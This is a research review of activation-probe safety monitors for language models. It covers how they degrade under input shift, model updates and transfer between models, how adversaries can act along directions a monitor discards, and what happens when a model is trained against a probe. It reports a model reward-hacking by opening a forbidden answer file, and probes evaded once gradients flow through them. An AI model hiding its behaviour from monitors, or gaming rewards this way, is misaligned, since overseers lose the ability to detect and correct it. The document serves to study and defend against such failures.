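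Averaging over the last 16 tokens also reduced the loss, to 0.9 points. But with a typo in every second word, the averaging probe lost 4.5 points, because the typos affected every nearby token.

Larger changes in the inputs reduced performance more. When David and colleagues left one of their 29 public datasets out of training and tested on it, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, even without typos. This could be because the probes lost relevant directions or because their fitted functions were wrong for unfamiliar activations, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Kramár and colleagues also report that probes perform poorly on multi-turn conversations, which they note are difficult for language models too.

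Some probes still work well on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) fitted probes to detect when a model confuses which items in its prompt belong together. A frozen probe still outperformed the model's own confidence in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the number of competing items was new. With two of these changes at once, it did so in five.

### Fine-tuning and other updates

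An update changes the activation that a given request produces, so even familiar requests can give a frozen probe unfamiliar input. Suppose the update multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix M. No information disappears, since

Bᵀx = (M⁻ᵀB)ᵀ(Mx)

and the sufficient directions are now the columns of M⁻ᵀB, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M transposed. A frozen probe still reads the old directions. If the class means are 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best AUROC is 0.92. After the activations rotate by 60° away from the probe's direction, the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.76, while a refitted one still has 0.92.

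Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still work after the model is updated. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and unsafe requests that a model should refuse. The twelve updates either quantized the model, which stores its numbers with less precision, or fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe task, update, layer and training sample.

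| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of combinations, and refusal probes were the least fragile, with large drops in 8%. In a sample of 42 combinations, refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so changes in the model explain most of these failures.

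Duan also repaired frozen probes without new labels by running the old and updated models on the same unlabeled prompts, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a smaller set of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. But the privacy probes returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, close to their original 0.855.

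Other studies also suggest that fine-tuning rarely erases the relevant information. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than on the base version, regardless of how many labels they were trained on.

A refitted probe can stay accurate while the model's behavior drifts. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of OLMo-3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling facts from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but the accuracy of probes refitted to those facts showed no trend. If a monitor treated a fact's presence in the activations as a sign that the model would answer correctly, it would be wrong more often by the end of training. To detect this change in the link between activations and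 behavior, the developer would have to refit the probe to the model's answers rather than to the facts.

### An unchanged ranking with a different alarm rate

A probe can fail seriously after a model update even though its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed when the model changed. In 18 such tests on pairs of public model versions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

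In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned one raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. If scores are normally distributed, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would have this effect without changing AUROC. Between two later versions of Mistral, recall instead fell from 74% to 37%. A user would probably notice so many more false alarms, but the drop in recall might go unnoticed.

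These changes come mostly from scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold. Changes in the mean and spread of harmless prompts' scores predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, without new labels, brought the rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests. The reset did not always restore recall, which in the worst case above was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

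Duan's method of mapping activations fixes a different problem. When Shire and Kim tried it with a general linear map, AUROC held up, but the false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, the false-positive rate was off by that much in 13 of 27 tests. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

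Fine-tuning for safety may disturb a safety probe more than other fine-tuning does. After 25 training steps on safety data, the probe's false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The activations for harmless prompts seem to have moved toward the side the probe classifies as harmful.

It is unclear why Duan found much larger drops in AUROC than Shire and Kim. Duan's probes read a single token and had at most 1,000 examples per task, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and used 4,000. Averaging may have made the drops smaller. In a second version of their later tests, Shire and Kim read only the last token, and AUROC fell by 0.048 in one case. But they also chose the layer and weight penalty again for that version, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

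### Moving a probe to another model

Replacing the model is a larger change, because the new activations may have a different width. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that in an ideal case, an invertible linear map converts one model's final activations into another's. This holds if the two models give every possible next token the same score on every input, and their final activations have the same width and meet some standard conditions.

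The internal representations of real models match only partly, so Lee and Kondor transfer only the directions that a set of existing probes uses. They remove the directions that none of the probes use, then align the rest using unlabeled texts that both models have processed. When they transferred 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, AUROC on Mistral was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for jailbreaks, down from 0.97 on Qwen.

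Their test with concepts outside the set is unusually clear evidence of a lost direction. Only 1.4% of a separate probe for privacy violations lay within the span of the set. On Mistral, this probe had an AUROC of 0.93 when the researchers aligned the full activations, but 0.68 when they aligned only the directions within that span. They treat low overlap with the set as a useful warning, since it shows in advance that nobody has checked whether the concept transfers.

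*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes an activation, taken across all layers, by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts. A probe trained on these angles in one model can run unchanged on another, without fitting a map between the models. Transferred probes kept on average between 85% and 99% of the original probes' margin over the chance AUROC of 0.5, depending on the task. Using angles also compresses the activation heavily, from over 100,000 numbers to 300 in some tests, but reduces accuracy within a single model only slightly.

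On one mathematical task, a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a problem did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where its AUROC was only 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79, so the information was present. The best explanation is that the angles relate to success differently in that model.

### From scores to alarms for agents

A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm when an agent works through many steps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that with a false-positive rate of 5% per reading, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent readings is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using the highest score in each safe task, or in whatever unit the alarm interrupts.

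Setting the alarm threshold reliably takes many safe tasks. If the developer uses the highest score among m safe tasks as the threshold, the chance that more than 5% of new safe tasks would exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ. This bound is below 5% only when m is at least 59. One of Gao's benchmarks had 23 suitable tasks, so no threshold could meet this standard and the monitor raised no alarms.

Another experiment tested whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A monitor that averaged activations over the request had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold may have been too high for the new tasks. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10%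 false alarms, raised them in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. If the true rate were 10%, chance would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher less than 0.2% of the time, so the safe scores had probably shifted between the calibration and test tasks.

Scores can also be too coarse for any useful threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) monitors records of agents' actions, not activations, and sorts each situation into one of a limited number of risk states. With a target of 10% false alarms, 25 of its 48 runs never raised an alert on the test data. During calibration, successful tasks had reached the highest-risk state so often that flagging that state would have exceeded the target. The monitor had put safe and unsafe situations in the same state, so the loss came from coarse scoring, not from a discarded direction or a change in the model.

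## What can an adversary do along the discarded directions?

An adversary looks for changes that the monitor misses, whereas the changes in inputs and models considered so far arose for reasons unrelated to the monitor. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have already evaded activation probes in published work. How much a low-dimensional monitor can miss depends on how the risk varies along the directions it discards.

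### Changes that leave the score fixed

Let ℓ(x) be the log-odds of unsafe behavior at activation x, and suppose an adversary changes x to x + δ. If Bᵀδ = 0, then Bᵀ(x + δ) = Bᵀx, so the monitor gives the same score. Such a change can alter the risk only if ℓ depends on a discarded direction.

To see by how much, split the gradient ∇ℓ(x) into a part that lies in the span of B's columns and a part r(x) at right angles to that span. The first part has a dot product of zero with δ, so for small changes

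ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ r(x)·δ

Among changes δ of length ε, the estimated increase in log-odds is largest when δ points along r(x), where it equals ε times the length of r(x). This estimate is exact when the log-odds are linear. Otherwise, if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the estimate is off by at most Lε²/2, which can be large. For example, if ℓ = −4 + x₂² and the monitor ignores x₂, then r is zero at x₂ = 0, so the estimated increase is zero, but moving x₂ by 3 raises the risk from 2% to 99%.

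A monitor that keeps every direction can still miss some changes. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small change at right angles to a smooth score's gradient leaves the score fixed. The inputs that share a score usually form a surface of d − 1 dimensions. This is harmless if the risk is the same everywhere on that surface, as it would be for an ideal monitor.

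### Average accuracy and the worst case

A monitor's average accuracy does limit how much the log-odds depend on discarded directions, but only on average. *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces* (2018) bounds the error of predicting a function from k directions. Applied to the log-odds, with the k leading eigenvectors of their gradient outer product as the directions, the bound is

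mean squared error ≤ C(λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues for the discarded directions. Their sum equals the average squared length of r(X). *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) gives a version for any fixed set of directions and notes that it depends on the distribution of inputs. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (2019) describes a case with exponentially distributed inputs in which C is infinite, so the bound says nothing.

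The following example shows why an average bound doesn't protect against an adversary. Suppose that

ℓ = −4 + 3x₁ + 3x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The monitor reads only x₁. The discarded term has a variance of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, about 1% of the total variance of 9.09 in the log-odds. Discarding x₂ loses about 0.004 of the 0.27 bits of information that the two numbers provide about the label. Few developers would notice this in a test.

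However, r = (0, 3) everywhere, so a change of length 2 can raise the log-odds by 6 without changing the score. For example, moving x₂ from 0 to 2 while x₁ = 0 takes the log-odds from −4 to 2 and the risk from 2% to 88%. The average loss is small because x₂ rarely moves far, but that doesn't limit how far an adversary can move it.

That move is 20 standard deviations, so a check on the discarded part of the activation would flag it. An adversary who had to keep x₂ within 3 standard deviations of its mean could add only 0.9 to the log-odds, raising the risk from 2% to 4%. When the log-odds are linear and the activations are normally distributed, a small average loss therefore protects against changes that stay within the ordinary range.

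This protection can fail when the log-odds are nonlinear. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies points drawn from two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point is labeled by the sphere it is on, so the label depends on the point's total length, and every direction is needed. Yet in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that ignores 62% of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴, because the squared length of the remaining 38% is almost always close to its expected share.

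An adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the coordinates the classifier ignores, so the classifier still places it on the inner sphere. For a typical point on the inner sphere, the ignored coordinates have a combined squared length of 0.62, and the rest have 0.38. Raising the 0.62 to 1.31 brings the total to 1.69, or 1.3², which puts the point on the outer sphere. The point moves by √1.31 − √0.62 ≈ 0.36, barely more than the 0.3 that separates the spheres. Random testing could in principle produce a point like this, but practically never would.

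Ordinary training can make this problem worse. Gilmer and colleagues took a network that classified every possible point correctly and kept training it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors. Another network, in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

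They also prove that, in high dimensions, any classifier with a small but fixed error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points on that sphere. It is unclear how far this applies to real data. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of images but was 6.59 away from an image on average. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it seems possible to increase this distance without lowering the error rate.

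### Outside the ordinary activations

A monitor can be sufficient on all ordinary data and still miss changes that move the activation outside the support of that data. The data don't define the risk there, but the model still computes an output, which may depend on directions that didn't matter on ordinary data.

We can see this by attaching a monitor to a small network from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. The network's input has four entries, and its output is the sum of three ReLU units. Only four inputs occur naturally:

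| Input | Label | x₁ + x₂ | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Behavior is unsafe when the output is positive, so a monitor that reads x₁ + x₂ makes no errors. It does not need to read x₃, which is always 1. But the third unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). If an adversary changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, −1, 0), this unit outputs 1 and the behavior becomes unsafe, while x₁ + x₂ stays at 0. Grant and colleagues call a route like this a hidden pathway. They contrast it with harmless changes, which do not affect the rest of the network.

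Training may do little to remove a network's sensitivity to directions that its training data do not use. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) considers training data that fill only some of the input's dimensions. Each training step changes the first-layer weights only along directions present in the data, so the weights along the unused directions keep their random starting values and can still affect the output. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, the gradient along the unused directions has a length of at least 0.35 with high probability. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces this sensitivity. The proof covers only two-layer networks and data in a linear subspace, so it is only suggestive for language models.

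Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give more direct evidence of such directions in language models. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defines a dormant direction as one along which activations barely differ between the prompts under study, but which can change the output when someone moves the activation along it. They found a direction in one layer that appeared to control how a model used the positions of names in a sentence. Replacing the activation's value along that direction with its value from another prompt cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Copying the whole layer's activation from that prompt produced no such drop. The direction had this effect because it combined a dormant direction with one along which activations varied between prompts without affecting the output.

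Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates and that is usually the input to probes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, so the risk there remains uncertain.

### An adversary who can only write text

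Most adversaries choose a prompt and can't set activations directly, which restricts the activations they can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a typical steering vector to an activation almost surely gives one that no prompt produces, since prompts can reach only isolated points. Even if someone chooses the vector to match a prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. In tests on three small models, they found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations, and the closest natural activations usually belonged to the original prompt.

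A successful change to a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. But the theorem rules out only exact matches, and the researchers leave open how close a prompt can get. An adversary rarely needs an exact match, since a nearby activation usually carries a similar risk. The adversary can also write text that never appears in ordinary traffic, so prompts can produce activations well outside those in a developer's dataset.

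Suppose that changes to the text can move the activation only within m dimensions near its current value, and that the monitor keeps k directions. An unseen change δ must lie within those m dimensions and satisfy Bᵀδ = 0, which imposes k conditions, so by this rough count at least m − k dimensions remain. With m = 50, a linear probe (k = 1) leaves at least 49 dimensions, while a monitor that reads 64 directions could leave none. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes the related point that data occupying few dimensions of a large space leave many directions in which to construct adversarial examples.

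Keeping extra directions could therefore help against an adversary even when ordinary data give no reason to keep them. But the monitor's later layers would also have to respond to those directions, and training on ordinary data doesn't guarantee that. The count is only a guide, because text changes in discrete steps and nobody knows the right value of m.

### Classifiers that ignore relevant changes

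Research on images gives the clearest evidence that trained networks discard information that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input changed so that a person would classify it differently but the network's output stays the same. More familiar adversarial examples change the output without changing the correct class.

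To find such examples, they built an image classifier that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers by an invertible rule. It uses only the first few numbers, one per class, to classify the image. They could combine these with the discarded numbers from a second image and invert the rule to make an image that looked like the second but received exactly the first one's class probabilities. A new classifier trained on the discarded numbers alone predicted the class better than the original. The discarded numbers were largely redundant on ordinary images, so ignoring them made little difference until someone combined numbers from different images.

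Jacobsen and colleagues then added a cue to images of handwritten digits. In one dataset, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit, and in the other, the background texture did. At test time, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

| Cue | Network | Error with cue | Error without a reliable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ResNet | 0% | 73.8% |
| Pixel | Invertible, standard loss | 0% | 57.1% |
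| Pixel | Invertible, new loss | 0.02% | 34.7% |
| Texture | ResNet | 0% | 87.8% |
| Texture | Invertible, standard loss | 0.18% | 73.7% |
| Texture | Invertible, new loss | 0.53% | 60.0% |

Either the cue or the digit's shape was enough to classify the training images, as in the earlier example where harmfulness and refusal were tied. The new loss trains a second classifier to predict the digit from the discarded numbers, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This forces the network to move information about the digit into the numbers it uses. The proof that this works does not cover cases where a number is informative only in combination with a discarded one, such as when the label depends on x₁x₂. The method also requires training the network, whereas developers usually add probes to finished models.

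Making a classifier robust to small changes can worsen this kind of failure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. But some changes that small turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with people 63% of the time on 100 images that an algorithm had changed within this limit, and 12% of the time on 50 that a researcher had edited by hand.

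The guarantee was correct, but it covered changes that the classifier should have responded to. A monitor could have the same problem. In the example where ℓ = −4 + 3x₁ + 3x₂, a monitor that gave the same verdict after every change of length 2 would have to ignore the move that raises the risk from 2% to 88%, even if it read x₂. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

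*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method then available improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. Balasubramanian and colleagues gradually changed a picture of a goose until it looked like a Scottish terrier, while a standard image classifier kept classifying it as a goose with high confidence. They could do the same with an adversarially trained classifier.

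*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes work by Feather and colleagues (2023), who generated images that matched a real image's activations at a chosen layer. Images that matched at deep layers looked like noise to people. Adversarial training made them easier to recognize than the other methods tested, but a gap remained. This result is more encouraging about adversarial training than that of Tramèr and colleagues, but the two don't conflict, because Feather and colleagues studied a network's internal layers and Tramèr and colleagues studied its final output.

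The tests may also account for part of the apparent failure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also misclassified many of the altered images that its most robust classifier got wrong, because the alterations had made the original labels invalid. Tests of a monitor likewise need to check whether the altered case is still unsafe, since a low score is correct if the change removed the harm.

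## What happens to a monitor when the model is trained against it?

A developer who has a probe for harmful answers can train the model against it by penalizing the model whenever the probe's score is high. The model can lower this penalty by giving fewer harmful answers, or by representing harmful answers in a way the probe doesn't detect. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the model's representations so that the probe misses harmful answers, but only as a side effect, whereas training against the probe directly rewards low scores.

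In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire published a detailed study of what monitors can still detect after a model is trained against them. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the study reports clear failures as well as successes.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues sort monitors into five levels by how much of the original monitor may change:

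| Level | Monitor | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Nothing |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | The model as well |

If level 1 fails and level 2 works, the activations still contain the evidence in a form that a linear probe can detect. Success at level 5 doesn't show whether the trained model's activations contain the evidence, because the separate model may work out from the text alone that an answer is harmful. The original probe needs no new data, but to refit a probe, a developer must run labeled examples of the behavior through the trained model.

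### Two ways to train on a score

Let s(τ) be the probe's score when the model reads a text τ that it has written, and let P(τ) be the probability that the model writes τ. Both depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E[s(τ)] = E[s(τ) ∇log P(τ)] + E[∇s(τ)]

Training against the first part makes high-scoring texts less likely, while training against the second lowers a given text's score without changing the text.

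For a linear probe, the second part pushes each activation in the direction −w and does not directly push it along the discarded directions. Suppose two entries of the activation both carry the evidence of harm, and the probe reads only the first. Training can then remove the evidence from the first entry and leave it in the second, where a refitted probe would find it.

A developer can drop the second part by treating the score as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning usually does with rewards. The model's activations still change from one update to the next, so the score of a given text can drift. The developer can prevent this drift by computing the score from the activations of a separate, frozen model that reads the same text.

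### A model that could peek at the answer

In their reward-hacking experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equaled a target, but the prompt gave only a range containing the target. A second file held the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. The model could succeed without opening the file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. A correct answer after n attempts earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so the reward was highest on the first attempt.

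With this reward alone, the model went from opening the forbidden file in about 15% of runs to all of them within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When training also penalized high probe scores, the model nearly stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. The penalty worked whether or not gradients passed through the score. The change also carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, where the original model opened a forbidden solution file 30% of the time and the models trained with the penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

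The researchers then ran texts from the original model through each trained model and tested whether a probe at layer 19 could tell forbidden file reads from permitted ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes (chance is 0.5). Each figure is averaged over three training runs.

| How the score entered training | Original probe after 150 updates | Refitted linear probe |
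|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Score as a plain reward, or from a frozen model | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57. All these models had almost stopped peeking, so their behavior didn't reveal that the monitor had failed on one of them. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the fall could come from shifted scores rather than from the probe ranking examples less accurately.

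### Harmful answers

The harmfulness experiment measured AUROC, which rules out that explanation. It builds on a method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), which passes gradients through a probe for harmful text and updates the probe after every change to the model. Fel and colleagues compared this method with a reward based on a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the model. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed.

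For each method, the next table shows the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of safe prompts. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
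| Mistral | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

In a comparison after 50 updates, passing gradients through the probe lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. Refitting the training probe along the way didn't prevent this. New linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86, so nearly all the evidence was still linearly readable. Using the same probe only as a reward left the original probe's AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86.

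They also tested the direct gradient on its own. Starting from a training loss that left the original probe's AUROC at 0.82 on Mistral and 0.84 on Llama, they added a penalty with gradients through that probe. The AUROC fell to 0.67 and 0.74, respectively. This is good evidence that the direct gradient causes most of the damage, and the puzzle experiment supports this conclusion. But each setting in the harmfulness experiment had only one training run, and the models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

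Longer training made the failure worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87. Switching to an original probe from a different layer would not have solved the problem, because the original probes had lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward.

The frozen copy preserved the probe's performance over long runs but not the quality of the answers. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85. But by then the models responded to harmful prompts with long moralizing passages or strings of refusals, and they answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts, respectively. The models had learned to produce text that scored well on the frozen copy, a failure that no harmfulness monitor would detect.

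### Moved, nonlinear or erased

A central subspace belongs to one model's activations, and training against a monitor can change it. Fel and colleagues describe three outcomes, which we can restate in terms of the needed directions:

| Outcome at the monitored layer | Central subspace after training | Monitor that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept moves | Contains directions that the original probe doesn't read | A new linear probe (level 2) |
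| The concept becomes nonlinear | Still has directions, but the class means are equal | A nonlinear probe (level 3), or a later layer (level 4) |
| The concept is erased | Zero dimensions | An earlier layer (level 4) or another model (level 5) |

The language models in both experiments fit the first row. Yet a concept's direction can rotate a long way without defeating the original probe. Under the frozen-copy reward, Mistral's difference-of-means direction rotated by about 50°, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. For example, suppose unsafe activations originally average 2 higher than safe ones on x₁, and a probe uses only x₁. After training, they average 2 higher on x₁ and 2.4 higher on x₂. The difference in means has rotated by 50°, but x₁ separates the classes as well as before. The original probe fails when the separation along its own direction shrinks, regardless of changes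 in other directions.

Training can also shift activations along many directions at once. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Rotating the activations back recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery required a more general linear correction of rank 16 to 64.

The second outcome occurred in the earlier LEACE experiment on the image model DINOv2, where linear probes failed at the edited layer but worked again at later layers.

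Erasure appeared in the same image model under a different penalty. Fel and colleagues penalized the product of two numbers: how strongly the background direction was present in the activation, and how sensitive the model's answer was to that direction. Because the product is zero if either number is zero, the model could satisfy the penalty by no longer representing the background, and the activations for land and water backgrounds collapsed together. When the researchers penalized only the sensitivity, the two groups stayed apart and a probe could still distinguish them.

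If training erases a concept from every token's activation at one layer, later layers can't restore it, but an earlier layer may still have it. In practice a developer can only observe that some set of probes fails, which doesn't prove the concept was erased. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise advises researchers who delete a probe's direction to fit a new probe before drawing any conclusion.

### Why a fixed projection leads to re-encoding

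Fel and colleagues explain the first outcome with a small linear network. Suppose a legitimate feature c and an unwanted feature u are independent, each with variance 1, and the network has to predict c + u. It stores c in one hidden number and u in a second, then adds the two. The developer then permanently deletes the second number, which is the limit of an increasingly strong penalty on that direction, and continues training.

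The prediction becomes c, so the error (prediction minus target) is −u. Let W_u be the list of weights with which the network writes u into its hidden numbers, w the weights with which it reads them, and P the projection that deletes the second number. For squared error, gradient descent changes W_u at the rate

−Pw · E[error × u] = (1, 0) × 1

At a learning rate of 0.1, the first hidden number is c + 0.1u after one step. Training continues until the prediction is c + u again. The weights that wrote u into the deleted number never change, because no gradient passes through the projection. The old probe's direction therefore stays deleted while the network uses u as before.

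The calculation also shows that re-encoding should not happen if using u would not help with the task, because the rate depends on the average product of the error and u, which is then zero. The new copy of u appears along the direction that already carries c, because the rest of the network reads from that direction. Deleting that direction too would damage c.

A developer might respond by finding and deleting the new direction at regular intervals. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network with nonlinear units. With 20 or more steps between deletions, the unwanted feature returned in linear form, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of its variance. With 10 or fewer steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The feature remained as an approximate product with a legitimate one, similar to x₁x₂ in the earlier example with files. The network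 still used it fully, with 80% accuracy just after a deletion, compared with a maximum possible accuracy of 65.2% without the feature.

This was a single run. In five runs of a slightly different version, deletions every 20 steps also produced the nonlinear code, so the critical frequency depends on the setup. Removing the nonlinear units above the deletion stopped the network from using the hidden feature, and its accuracy fell to chance.

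### Should developers train on these signals at all?

Many people in AI safety call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", after a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. They mainly worry about losing an independent check. A developer who trains only on a model's outputs can still examine its activations for problems that the outputs don't show. If the developer trains on the activations too and the bad behavior seems to stop, it may only have become harder to see. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that the training pressure moves to the parts of a model that nobody understands.

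*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* frames the objection in terms of natural selection. Suppose each round of training produces ten new bad tendencies, and a monitor detects nine of them, which the developer then trains away. After 20 rounds, 20 tendencies remain, and the monitor detects none of them. This argument seems to me the hardest to answer because it doesn't require any representation to change, so it applies even when the reward comes from a frozen copy. The tests above don't address it, because they measured whether probes still detect known kinds of bad behavior. The post proposes that companies evaluate the model as it was before such training and publish that version alongside the new one.

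In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and that only evidence can show whether activations are a worse stand-in than outputs. Some goals may also be easier to specify through activations, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. A penalty doesn't have to prevent every evasion. If the model has an acceptable way to do the task, evading the penalty only has to be harder than doing the task that way. The puzzle experiment fits this argument well, since the model had an honest way to succeed and used it.

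Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check that critics want to protect. A commenter on his essay replied that AI companies tend to adopt useful methods unless someone has shown that those methods hide problems, so waiting for evidence makes adoption more likely.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This would help if the two sets fail independently, but two linear probes for the same concept can fail together, as the probes across Mistral's layers did.

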